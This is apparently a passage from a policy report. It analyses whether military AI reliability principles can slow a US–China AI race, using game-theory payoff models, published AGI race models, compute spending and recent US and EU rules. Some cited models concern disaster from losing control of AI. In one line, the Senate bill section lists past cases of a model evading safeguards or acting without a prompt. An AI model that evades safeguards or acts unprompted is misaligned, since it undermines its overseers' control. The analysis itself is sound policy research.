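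These pressures are weakest between the United States and China, whose rivalry drives most of the worry about a race. China doesn't need NATO's certificates, and its army buys mainly from Chinese suppliers. Tsinghua University in Beijing and the Brookings Institution in Washington still run an unofficial dialogue on AI and security, and at A Coruña Tsinghua's researchers discussed confidence-building measures with UNIDIR. The American delegation in Geneva has proposed that states voluntarily exchange information on how they apply the law of war to autonomous weapons, which it described as a way to build confidence. India made a similar suggestion. Such an exchange would let each side ask the other what it tests for, though it would not prove that anyone's weapons were reliable.

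## How safety rules could slow a race or speed it up

Rival governments can't check each other's tests, so each has to guess what the other will do when deciding how much to test. A simple game with invented numbers shows when they might still keep a shared promise to test.

In a simple model, two states are developing the same kind of military AI. Each can test its system fully, or cut the testing and field it sooner. Winning brings an advantage worth 100. If both states test or both cut, neither is faster, so each gets 50. If only one cuts, it gets the full 100. Tested systems always work, but an untested one fails with probability q. If the winning system fails, neither state gains the advantage and each loses 50. The failure might be a false warning that starts a war neither side wanted.

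Suppose q is 0.2. If only one state cuts, it has an 80% chance of gaining 100 and a 20% chance of losing 50, for an average of 70. Its rival cannot win but shares the harm from a failure, so it averages −10. If both cut, each has an 80% chance of gaining 50 and a 20% chance of losing 50, for an average of 30. The table lists state A's payoff first.

| | B tests | B cuts |
|---|---|---|
| A tests | 50, 50 | −10, 70 |
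| A cuts | 70, −10 | 30, 30 |

If A expects B to test, A gets 70 by cutting and 50 by testing. If A expects B to cut, A gets 30 by cutting and −10 by testing. A gets more by cutting either way, and B faces the same choice. So both cut and get 30, although each would get 50 if both tested. This is the prisoner's dilemma that the Dutch defence minister saw in military AI. A promise to test doesn't change these numbers, so each state has a reason to make the promise and then break it.

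### When both sides would test

Mutual testing is stable if the risk of failure, q, is high enough. A state that skips testing while its rival tests has an expected payoff of 100(1 − q) − 50q, or 100 − 150q. When q exceeds 1/3, this is less than the 50 it would get by testing, so a state that expects its rival to test does better by testing too.

Mutual cutting also remains stable. If its rival cuts, a state gets −50q by testing and 50 − 100q by cutting, which is higher for every q below 1. When q is 0.5, for example, each state gets 50 if both test and 0 if both cut, but a state that tests alone gets −25. Testing is therefore the better choice only if a state thinks the chance that its rival will test is above (1 − q)/(2q). That threshold is 75% when q is 0.4, 50% when q is 0.5 and 12.5% when q is 0.8.

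A reliability principle can affect this game by changing what governments believe about the risk. If untested systems fail half the time but both governments think they fail one time in five, both will cut testing. A government could correct its own estimate by testing honestly, and its rival's by publishing the results. But the decision also depends on how bad leaders think losing would be. Lawfare reported Vice President JD Vance's concern that an American pause for safety could leave the country "enslaved" to AI under Chinese control. Someone who believes that will accept a much higher risk of failure before agreeing to wait.

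Verification can help by making each side more confident that the other is testing. When q is below 1/3, that confidence is not enough, because a state gains by cutting testing even if it is certain its rival will test. The rule then needs a penalty. When q is 0.2, a state that cuts alone gains 20, so a penalty above 20 would make mutual testing stable. The penalty would have to exceed 40 to make testing the better choice even against a rival that cuts. The international declarations on military AI have no penalty.

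### What the game leaves out

The game is played once, whereas real states compete for decades and can respond when they catch a rival cheating. In the game, the two sides are equal, the state that comes second gets nothing, and testing removes all risk. In practice, tests miss some risks, and a state that comes second can learn from the winner's mistakes. The game also treats each government as a single player, but a minister who wants a success before an election may think the prize is larger and the risk smaller than the country's generals do.

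The game leaves out development, which is its most important omission for the pace of AI. If both states test, they field their systems later, but nothing in the game stops their engineers from building more powerful ones in the meantime. The result also depends on the numbers chosen. Raising the shared loss from 50 to 200 would lower the threshold for stable testing from 1/3 to 1/6, and nobody knows the right figure for a real weapon.

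### Published models of AI races

Researchers have built more detailed versions of this game, mostly about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could replace human thinking in most or all economic and military tasks. The prize and the possible disaster are much larger in these versions than for software that finds vehicles.

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modelled n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team is randomly assigned a capability between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team gets 1 if it wins without a disaster, 1 − e if a rival does, and 0 if there is a disaster. Here e is the level of enmity between teams, so at e = 1 losing is as bad as a disaster.

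Suppose no team knows any team's capability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by about ε/µ, and winning is worth s × e more than losing. But lowering safety also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway. These effects balance at s = µ/en, so the probability of disaster is 1 − µ/en, or zero if µ is at least en. The table uses the model's formulas with µ = 1.

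| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Hostility between teams raises the danger, and adding more teams usually does too. Teams are safest when they know nothing about capabilities, because a team that learns that a rival is close has a reason to take more risk.

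*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that learn about a dangerous technology over time. In each period, a state can wait, deploy a weaker version that it understands well, or deploy the strongest version it can build. The model assumes that a disaster is worse for both states than losing the race.

They found that making a technology safer can make the race more dangerous. In one example with fairly low enmity, both states deploy their strongest versions at every stage if each attempt carries less than about a 17% chance of disaster. Above 20%, both can hold back until they know more. Cutting the risk of each attempt from 21% to 16% would therefore raise the overall chance of disaster. The same thing can happen in the simple game. If q is 0.4 and the states trust each other, both test and nothing fails. If engineers then halve q to 0.2, both states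 cut testing, and the chance of failure rises from zero to 20%.

Stafford and colleagues also found that a race can be more dangerous when one state is somewhat behind than when the two are close. A state that is far behind tends to give up, but one that is only somewhat behind and strongly averse to losing may gamble on a system it barely understands, then become more careful once it catches up. A government that thinks it is narrowly losing would therefore find a testing principle hardest to keep, and Washington and Beijing could both think they are narrowly losing at the same time.

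Later researchers have questioned whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman (2024) called the race to superintelligence (AI that greatly exceeds human ability in nearly every field) a "trust dilemma", in which states that care most about survival would prefer mutual restraint if they could rely on each other. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, published by the research organisation RAND, showed that the race could be either kind of dilemma. In their model, the first country to reach AGI receives a payoff of A and the other receives B. A careful country racing against a hasty one still comes first with probability x, and haste by either country reduces both payoffs by c. The race is a prisoner's dilemma if c is less than (0.5 − x)(A − B). If c is greater, mutual caution becomes stable, but mutual haste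 is stable too. With A at 100, B at 20 and x at 0.25, the threshold for c is 20.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model two states, one of which can be ahead. Depending on the size of the lead and the harm from losing control of the AI, both states pause, both race, both would pause if they trusted each other, or the leader pauses while the laggard races. The pressure to race is greatest when the states are nearly level. They argue that a moratorium on superintelligence could serve each state's own interests, and cite polls and expert statements as signs that people increasingly fear the risk. They concede that there currently seems to be little room for a moratorium. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, is more pessimistic. In his basic model of the United States and China, each side sabotages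 the other, and the prospect of pre-emptive strikes makes matters worse. Cooperation becomes possible only when he adds dangers that build up over time and threaten both countries.

### Rules that reduce the speed of development

Most of these models ask whether competitors take precautions. Several from 2026 also ask how fast they go.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can change their speed of development at any time while safety research advances at a steady rate. Once the leader's capability gets ahead of safety, a disaster could end both companies' profits. At low risk, the companies race. At medium risk, racing and keeping pace with safety research are both stable, much as testing and cutting are in the simple game when q is above 1/3. At high risk, only keeping pace is stable, because a leader gains by slowing down even if its rival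 never does. In the simple game, testing is never the only stable outcome, because a state that tests alone cannot prevent its rival's failure.

The boundaries between the regions lie at hazard rates of (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, where α is how much a company's own progress raises its profits, β is how much its rival's progress lowers them, and g is the speed of safety research as a share of the maximum speed of development. With α at 2, β at 1 and g at 0.5, companies always race when the hazard rate is below 0.5 and always pace when it is above 1. If the hazard above the safety line is constant, raising g to 0.9 lowers these boundaries to 0.1 and 0.2, so a much smaller danger is enough to sustain restraint.

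Faster safety research favours caution in Fudenberg and Koh's model because it lets careful companies advance faster, so they give up less by being careful. It can undermine caution in the model by Stafford and colleagues, where the research makes the reckless option less dangerous. For a defence ministry, better test methods that shorten a four-month trial are the first kind of research and should make a testing rule easier to keep.

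Secrecy makes restraint harder. If a company's new models become visible only when it deploys them, it can build up a lead before its rival responds. At medium risk, pacing may then survive only if the delay before deployment is short. Armstrong and colleagues found information dangerous, but the teams in their model learn how strong their rivals are and choose only once. The companies in Fudenberg and Koh's model learn what their rivals are doing and can respond. Inspectors who report that a rival is keeping its promise are therefore more useful for restraint than spies who report that it has nearly caught up.

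Even monitoring conduct can do harm. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), which presents an earlier model, assumes that each company can stop for good but suspects that its rival might be the kind that never stops. With little trust, both race until disaster. With moderate trust, both may stop at once or neither may. Faster monitoring can then make things worse before it makes them better, because each company is tempted to wait until it sees the other stop.

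*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) found that dividing an industry's resources among more companies shifts those resources from safety to speed. In the paper's model, companies in a large enough market keep racing even when they expect reaching AGI to do them more harm than good.

The closest parallel to the reliability principles that has been modelled is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026. According to *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), the accord commits them to safety controls and audits but sets no penalties and no limit on speed. Gan modelled three companies moving from AI that automates software engineering for machine learning to AI that outperforms human scientists in every field. In the model, this takes 18 months if the companies race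 and 69 months if a common rule limits how much research each does. The rule cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to about 4%. Requiring every company to devote a quarter of its computing power to safety, up from 5%, cuts the probability only to about 54%. Gan concluded that the accord's audits could reduce risk but would not slow the race, because each company would still gain as much from speed.

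The 18 months and the 75% are unmeasured judgments from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan's result also depends on audits taking no time. The Pentagon's tests happen before fielding and can delay a system, so they could slow fielding, unlike the accord. The two are more alike in how they affect the development of new models, because the Pentagon's principles don't limit speed either.

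### Whether unsafe systems are ineffective

American officials have long denied that safety and speed conflict. When Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks presented a strategy for adopting AI faster in November 2023, she said that "unsafe systems are ineffective systems" (Clark, 2023, *DOD releases AI adoption strategy*). If she was right, a military that cuts back on testing makes its own systems less effective, and its rivals have no reason to copy it.

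Suppose that in the simple game, only the state that causes a failure loses 50, and its rival then gets a chance at the prize. A state that tests while its rival skips testing now gets 100q, because it collects the prize whenever the rival's system fails. When the chance of failure, q, is 0.5, testing is worth 50 to that state, and skipping it would be worth only about 19. Testing is the better choice whatever the rival does if q is above 1/3, so neither state needs to trust or inspect the other. Below 1/3, both states still skip testing. Hicks's argument therefore holds only if failures are frequent enough and the state that skipped testing bears the loss.

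A side that cuts testing must also suffer the consequences soon enough to be deterred. If the fault appears only after that side has won the prize, being the only one to cut testing yields 100 − 50q, which is more than 50 for every q below 1. A loitering munition that cannot find tanks will fail its owner in the first battle, but one that finds tanks and sometimes hits farmers' lorries does its owner much less harm. A flaw that an enemy can exploit may stay hidden through years of peace, until the officials who skipped the tests have moved on. If an unreliable warning system starts a war, both sides suffer.

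Even the prospect of immediate harm to itself may not stop a state from cutting corners on safety. Stafford and colleagues examined a version of their model in which a disaster harms mainly the state that deployed the technology, and found that states still cut corners because losing to a rival also harms them. They cite the American military's rapid shift from biplanes to jets around the Second World War, when aviation accidents on American soil killed more than 15,000 people. The military continued the shift even though it suffered much of this harm itself.

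*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment with human players that points the same way. Players raced in pairs, repeatedly choosing between safe and unsafe development. An unsafe choice moved a player forward 1.5 steps instead of one and brought a larger immediate payoff, but raised that player's own risk of a setback at the end. Raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% did not detectably change how often players chose the unsafe option. They chose it more often after their opponent had done so, and falling behind also seemed to encourage it. These results are consistent with the concern that people respond more to their rival than to the risk. They are at most suggestive, however, because the last two comparisons were not planned in advance and the players were volunteers in a game, not military leaders.

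Hicks's argument, where it holds, explains why militaries test their AI, but it doesn't imply that testing slows a race. If reliable software makes American weapons more effective, China has more reason to hurry. In its Responsible AI programme, the Pentagon also counted on trust to speed up the adoption of AI.

### Safety locks in the nuclear arms race

Nuclear weapons are the clearest precedent for safety rules within an arms race. Stafford and colleagues describe how President Eisenhower gave commanders in Europe authority to use nuclear weapons if the Soviet Union invaded, so that they could act even if they lost contact with Washington, although he knew this raised the risk of "something foolish down the chain of command". One remedy was the permissive action link, a lock that keeps a warhead from launching or detonating until someone enters a secret code.

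President Kennedy ordered these locks for American warheads in Europe in 1962. The American stockpile kept growing until it passed 31,000 warheads in 1967, and the Soviet stockpile grew into the 1980s. The locks restricted who could use a weapon but didn't limit how many either country built. They may even have helped the build-up by making it less risky to keep warheads at bases shared with allies.

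The United States put locks on its nuclear weapons without waiting for proof that the Soviet Union had done the same. An American warhead in the wrong hands threatened the United States whatever Moscow did, so the locks were worth having even if the Soviet Union had none. Testing is worthwhile for the same reason in the version of the game where a side that cuts testing bears the harm itself. In 1971 the two governments agreed to guard against accidental and unauthorised use, but each decided for itself what improvements it needed. Separate agreements, starting in 1972, limited the number of missile launchers.

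Reliability rules for AI are more like the code locks on nuclear warheads than the limits on missile launchers, but they are harder to apply. A lock either accepts a code or doesn't, and a warhead stays much the same for years, whereas updates to an AI system keep making its earlier test results out of date.

### Whether military AI is an arms race

Some analysts think the comparison with the nuclear competition is misleading. Paul Scharre, a defence analyst at the Washington think tank CNAS, opened *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) with "There is no AI arms race." In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, he said that AI accounted for roughly 1% of the American defence budget and described an "adoption competition" over which military could use the technology best. *AI and Arms Races*, from CEPA, another Washington think tank, argues that profit-seeking companies drive most AI development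 and that the leading ones are not building weapons, so revenue and market share measure success better than arsenals do.

In 2018 Michael Griffin, who then oversaw the Pentagon's research, said that there might be an AI arms race "but we're not yet in it", according to CNAS's *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021). The Pentagon now explicitly calls military AI a race.

Since 2021, Scharre's description has come to fit autonomous weapons less well, though it still fits much of what militaries do with AI, such as giving chatbots to office staff. The Pentagon's $54 billion request for its autonomous warfare group is several times 1% of any recent American defence budget, although it would pay for drones as well as AI. Commercial AI has also become harder to separate from weapons. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *How AI-enabled Targeting Could Intensify Global Arms Competition*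 reports that in May 2026 seven AI companies agreed to put their systems on the Pentagon's classified networks, after American forces had used AI decision aids in the war with Iran.

The models require only a capability race, which can happen even when spending is modest, so the choice of term matters less for them than it may seem. Scharre himself warned that the perception of an arms race could lead competitors to cut corners on testing and deploy unsafe systems. He had already argued in CNAS's *Killer Apps* (2019) that the race narrative creates new risks. A government that tells its officials they are in a race also gives its rival reason to expect it to test less, and in the simple game, a state that expects less testing from its rival does best by testing less too.

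## Whether the principles reach the computing power behind frontier AI

The race models assume that competitors can keep building stronger AI, which in practice takes more and more computing power, or compute. A common rule of thumb estimates the number of calculations in a training run, C, as

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in its training data. Passing one token through the model takes about two calculations per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. A model with a trillion parameters that learns from 17 trillion tokens therefore needs about 10²⁶ calculations. Better methods and data also help, but the largest training runs have generally produced the most capable models. A limit on compute would therefore act on the race more directly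 than a rule about how soldiers use the results.

Private companies pay for most of this compute. President Biden acknowledged in his January 2025 executive order on AI infrastructure (GovInfo) that training clusters need "enormous private-sector investments". The table compares the companies' plans with the Pentagon's. The company figures come from Fortune's October 2026 article *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree...*, the budget figures from the Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026), and the value of the contracts from Vincent's *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (2026).

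| Spender | Purpose | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Capital spending planned for 2026 | About $220 billion |
| Alphabet | Capital spending planned for 2026 | Up to $205 billion |
| Microsoft | Capital spending planned for 2026 | About $170 billion |
| Meta | Capital spending planned for 2026 | Up to $145 billion |
| Pentagon | AI infrastructure, requested for fiscal year 2027 | $46 billion |
| Pentagon | Other AI items in the same request, excluding drones | $2.9 billion |
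| Pentagon | Contracts with four frontier AI companies, 2025 | Up to $0.8 billion in total |

The comparison is rough because the companies' totals include buildings and equipment unrelated to AI, and the Pentagon also pays for AI through other parts of its budget. But the gap is too large for these differences to explain. The four companies plan to spend up to $740 billion. The $46 billion request is about 6% of that, and the 2025 contracts are about 0.1%. Most frontier training would probably go ahead even if the Pentagon bought nothing.

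### From chips to military use

Suppose the Army wants to build a new vehicle finder on a frontier model. A chip company designs the processors, and a cloud company installs tens of thousands of them in a data centre. An AI company trains the model there and releases it. The Army or a contractor then adapts the model with military images, and analysts start using it. The table shows where in this process the Pentagon's 2020 principles and the assurance rule in NSPM-11, the president's June 2026 memorandum, apply.

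| Link | Who usually decides | 2020 principles | NSPM-11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Chip companies | Don't apply | Security practices for hardware that agencies rely on |
| Data centre | Cloud and AI companies | Don't apply to commercial sites | Security practices for sites that agencies rely on |
| Training run | AI company | Apply only if the Pentagon trains the model | Bears on it indirectly, when an agency adopts the model |
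| Finished model | AI company | Apply once the Pentagon takes it up | Applies once an agency adopts it |
| Military adaptation | Agency or contractor | Apply | Applies |
| Use | Commanders and analysts | Apply | Applies |

NSPM-11 covers earlier parts of the AI supply chain than the principles do. The White House defined the "AI technology stack" to include chips, servers and cloud services, and defined AI security as protection across that stack "from design through deployment". Agencies therefore have grounds to ask whether somebody has tampered with a chip. Such questions concern protecting hardware from spies and saboteurs. They don't limit how much computing power a company builds, so it could answer them all satisfactorily and still double the size of its data centre.

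The assurance rule also partly applies to training, because agencies must assure that the AI they adopt is "designed to be" reliable, and developers do much of that design during training. The Army could ask what images the model learned from and how the company tested it during training. But the duty falls on the Army and arises only when the Army wants the model, so the rule doesn't require a company that sells nothing to the government to answer such questions.

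Neither document limits the size or capability of a model at any link. The closest thing to a limit is the phrase "explicit, well-defined uses" in the 2020 principle on reliability. A frontier training run has no such use, because it is meant to produce a model that can help with almost anything. If the Pentagon ever did such a run itself, a strict reader could argue that it had broken the principle before testing began. The department could easily reply that it defines the uses later, for each adapted version, much as it already does with commercial chatbots.

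A reliability requirement could even increase demand for compute. If the new vehicle finder misses too many vehicles under netting, the Army can collect more images, narrow the conditions of use, or wait for the company's next model. Waiting takes the least effort, and it rewards the company for a larger training run.

### Government programmes that add compute

Several federal programmes aim to increase the supply of compute. In the January 2026 strategy, the Department of War promised "substantial resources" for AI computing "from datacenters to the edge", meaning from large central sites to small computers in the field. GovWin's *A Wartime Approach to AI* (2026), a market analysis for contractors, highlighted the plan to put new data centres on Pentagon land. In July 2025, President Trump had ordered the Defense, Energy and Interior departments to authorise data centres on suitable federal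 sites, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Accelerates Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025).

The Pentagon also wants to own more of its computing. It told Congress that buying scattered clusters of graphics processors, the chips that do most AI work, was inefficient and "fiscally unsustainable". The $46 billion would pay for shared infrastructure, regional centres in the United States and abroad, and portable units that fit in containers. The regional centres would support a "strategic training core", so the Pentagon apparently expects to train models as well as run them. DefenseScoop's *DOD wants nearly $30 billion to modernize its AI supercomputing arsenal* describes a $29.5 billion plan, the AI Arsenal initiative, to build secure data centres and fill them with processors and supercomputers. The two requests probably overlap, since officials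 said both were needed to replace scattered clusters, so adding them together could count some of the money twice.

If the Pentagon becomes a developer, its principles will cover more of the development process. To satisfy the "traceable" principle, its staff will have to document the data and methods behind a training run, but they can still make the run as large as their budget allows.

NSPM-11 gave officials until early September 2026 to draw up a roadmap for giving national security agencies "adequate access to advanced computing resources". The roadmap should include new high-security computing facilities. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* says these will run future AI systems at scale, which suggests that they are mainly for using models. The roadmap should also include an AI test range for national security uses, if Congress pays for it. With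 enough processors, the range could test a system on thousands of simulated cases before an operator sees it. That computing power would support both reliability and speed by helping the Army meet a 30-day deadline without skipping tests.

The largest civilian programme is the Genesis Mission, which Trump created in November 2025 to apply AI to science. The White House's order *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025) opens by describing a "race for global technology dominance" and compares the effort with the Manhattan Project. It directs the Energy Department to combine its supercomputers, cloud services and scientific data into one platform capable of "large-scale model training". The order has detailed provisions on cybersecurity, classification and access to data, but it sets no reliability standard for the models and does not require the annual report to the president to cover how often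 they are wrong.

Genesis has military uses too. NSPM-11 directs the energy secretary to work through it on AI for national security missions, and the Pentagon promises in its strategy to support and use the Genesis platform. By summer 2026 the War Department was one of more than 15 participating agencies, according to GovCIO Media's *More agencies join Genesis Mission to further AI-enabled research* (2026). The Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission Infrastructure Team* describes the platform as spanning open and classified systems and including facilities of the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains American warheads.

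*Genesis Mission* (Myshatyn, 2026) puts the combined speed of the Energy Department's supercomputers at more than four zettaFLOPs, or 4 × 10²¹ low-precision calculations a second. At that speed, the trillion-parameter training run described earlier would take about seven hours. A real run would take much longer because the machines are in different laboratories and no training run uses its processors at full capacity. Even so, the government owns enough hardware to train a model that would have been considered very large a few years ago.

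It is less clear how much of this is new. In online notes on Genesis, Lockwood pointed to funding that predates the programme and concluded that the department appeared to be relabelling existing money. If so, Genesis has changed the purpose of the supercomputers more than their number.

The Pentagon's own plans have run into trouble in Congress. The $46 billion is part of a $350 billion request that the administration wanted to pass through reconciliation, a procedure that lets a simple majority of the Senate approve spending. Nearly all of the money for the autonomous warfare group is in the same request, since Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (2026) reported that the base budget held only $1 billion of it. In late August, CSIS's *Tracking FY 2027 Defense Appropriations, Reconciliation, and the Supplemental Request* (2026) found that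 the House and Senate budget plans allowed just $60 billion for defence through reconciliation. Senator Chris Coons, the senior Democrat on the Senate's defence spending subcommittee, said in November that Congress was "out of time" to use it, according to Beinart's *Coons* (2026).

Coons is in the opposition party, and lawmakers could still fund the projects through the ordinary budget with votes from both parties. But the senators who resisted the request were worried about the deficit, the midterm elections and voter identification rules, and some wanted more money for defence. This budget dispute has held up the Pentagon's largest AI computing plan, and AI reliability played no evident part in it.

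### Rules that do refer to compute or frontier models

Governments have written other rules that act earlier in the chain. The table compares four of them.

| Measure | Trigger | What companies must do | Effect on a race |
|---|---|---|---|
| US reporting rule, 2023 to January 2025 | A training run above 10²⁶ operations | Report to the government | Informed the government |
| US chip export controls, since 2022 | A chip's performance and destination | Obtain a licence to export | Slow China and steer the competition |
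| EU AI Act, in stages since 2024 | A training run above 10²⁵ operations | Test the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents | Informs and steers; can delay release in Europe |
| US order of 2 June 2026 | Skill at hacking, by a classified test | Nothing, though they may offer early access | Informs the government; may briefly delay release |

The reporting rule came from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. Companies had to report to the government any training runs above 10²⁶ operations, how they protected the resulting models, and how those models performed in safety tests. The order set a lower threshold of 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological data, and it required owners of very large computing clusters to report the clusters' locations and computing power. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, which Hegseth later threatened to use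 to obtain Claude from Anthropic.

A company that filed its reports could train a model of any size, so the rule caused no delay beyond, perhaps, some paperwork. It did give officials a record of who was training what, which they would need before they could impose a limit. Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

Export controls do restrict compute, but only for some competitors. In October 2022 the Commerce Department began requiring licences to send China the most powerful AI chips and the machines that make them, partly out of concern that the chips could help modernise the Chinese military. The government has since tightened and loosened the rules several times. In December 2025, Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers if the United States received a quarter of the revenue.

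These controls are part of the competition. They aim to keep the United States ahead, and they leave American companies free to buy as many chips as they can afford. They also give China a reason to make its own chips. In the model by Stafford and colleagues, a state is most tempted to gamble on a system it barely understands when it is somewhat behind but still in contention, and the controls could put China in that position. NSPM-11 adds a similar protection for models by directing agencies to help companies guard against "malicious distillation attacks", in which a rival avoids much of the cost of development by training its own model on the answers of a stronger one.

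The European Union's AI Act sets a lower general threshold than the American reporting rule did. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a "systemic risk", though the developer may try to rebut this. Developers may train models above the threshold, but they must notify the European Commission, test the models against deliberate attacks, assess and reduce serious risks, and report serious incidents. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and to restrict a model's sale in Europe. A company might delay a European release to finish its tests, and might apply the same tests everywhere because it trains one model for all its customers.

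The Act excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A French army system for choosing targets would fall outside it, even if training the underlying model had taken 10²⁷ operations. But because the exclusion applies only to systems with no other use, a developer that sells the same general-purpose model to European businesses still has to meet the Act's requirements for that model, whatever the French army does with it. The Act can therefore affect a frontier model that later ends up in a weapon, through the model's civilian sales, but it doesn't regulate the weapon. The Pentagon's principles do almost the reverse, since they cover the weapon and leave the training run to the developer.

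Trump's order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, classifies models by capability rather than by a compute threshold. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which is part of the Pentagon, decides whether a model is a "covered frontier model" based on its "advanced cyber capabilities". A capability test can cover a small model that better methods have made dangerous and exclude a huge one that is harmless. But a company cannot know before training whether its model will be covered, whereas it can estimate compute in advance.

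Developers that choose to take part can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order expressly denies officials the authority to create a mandatory licence or permit for new models. In *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026), the law firm Skadden still advised developers to consider allowing for the 30 days in their release schedules, and thought the arrangement might become a foundation for stronger oversight.

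The order's history gives unusually direct evidence of how race pressure affects such rules. Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that Trump planned to sign an earlier draft on 21 May but withdrew it over concerns that it would "get in the way of" American competitiveness. That draft would have allowed the government up to 90 days of access. Some industry officials wanted 14 days, and the signed order set the limit at 30, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The fear of falling behind thus cut the maximum review period by two-thirds, even though the review was voluntary.

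The government already had agreements to test some models before release. In May, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the successor to the AI Safety Institute, announced that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI would let it examine unreleased models. Anthropic and OpenAI had similar agreements, and the centre had completed more than 40 assessments, according to SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026).

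Outsiders can't tell how much the June order has added. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the White House discussed its review framework with a small group of companies on 4 August and decided not to publish it. The companies present agreed to the arrangement, but Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) noted that the public and much of the industry did not know the thresholds, which models they covered, or who the trusted partners were. This secrecy also limits the effect on a race with China, because an American review could reassure Beijing only if Beijing could see that it had taken place and roughly what it involved.

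The review could still help military testers, since access before release would give them a head start on the Pentagon's 30-day target. But the classified tests measure how well a model can hack, so testers would learn little from them about how well it identifies vehicles.

### Whether military buying can shape or slow development

The principles might still affect frontier development through the Pentagon's purchases. Training is so expensive that developers would rather build one base model and sell it to everybody. If the Pentagon refused to buy a model without records of its training data, a measured error rate and notice of every change, the developer might find it cheaper to meet those terms for all its customers, and the standard would then influence models the military never uses. In its analysis of NSPM-11, Crowell & Moring expected officials to turn the memorandum's pillars, including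 assurance, into contract requirements.

Reliability requirements affect the main training run only if a developer has to meet them in the base model. Developers can meet many others later by adapting a separate government version, as Anthropic did with Claude Gov. Records of the training data are hard to produce after the fact, so requiring them would affect the main training run. If the Army required fewer mistakes on images of desert, however, that would probably affect only its own version.

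The most developed proposal of this kind is a Senate bill, the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act of 2026, from the Republican Jim Banks and the Democrat Kirsten Gillibrand. As Vincent described it, the bill would apply to companies with Pentagon AI deals worth $100 million or more, subject to some other conditions. They would have to report:

- their security practices, and who has access to the training process and the model's weights (its learned parameters);
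- any theft of weights or similar security incident, within 72 hours of discovering it;
- serious flaws or worrying behaviour, within seven days of finding that the issue is material;
- past occasions when a model evaded safeguards or acted without a prompt.

They would also have to certify every 90 days that their information was still accurate. The Pentagon would learn much more than it does from testing a finished product, because a model's behaviour in the developer's laboratory can reveal faults that a short military trial misses. The Air Force has complained that suppliers disclosed too little about their models, which suggests the information would be useful.

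The bill would have less influence on the pace of development. It would require reports and provide voluntary guidance, but it would not give the Pentagon power to stop a training run. Its sponsors also want different things. Gillibrand spoke of "commonsense guardrails", whereas Banks wanted to stop insider threats and "maintain America's critical AI advantage". Better protection against theft might make a developer more willing to train its strongest models. In October the bill was still a proposal.

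Testing could also slow development by delaying military payments, but this is unlikely at present because the payments are small relative to the companies' spending. If a failed test held up a two-year, $200 million contract for four months, it would postpone about $33 million, assuming even payments. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together plan to spend that much on capital projects roughly every 24 minutes. The effect would be larger if Congress funded the Pentagon's $46 billion computing plan, but reliability tests apply to the models that run in a data centre and need not delay an order for its chips.

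The closest thing to an experiment is Anthropic's loss of its Pentagon business in early 2026. A demanding reliability test might have delayed that income, but the company lost all of it and still went on building more powerful models. Similarly, OpenAI kept releasing newer models to the public during the 18 months Microsoft spent bringing GPT-4 to the government's top-secret cloud. Neither case involved a failed reliability test, and both developers had large civilian markets. A delay would hurt a firm that depended mainly on military orders much more, but such firms seldom pay for frontier training runs.

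No developer is known to have changed a frontier training run to meet a Pentagon reliability standard, or to have delayed a run because of a test requirement. The Pentagon's clearest signal to suppliers in 2026 was its 30-day target for new models, and it set no comparable target for their failure rate.
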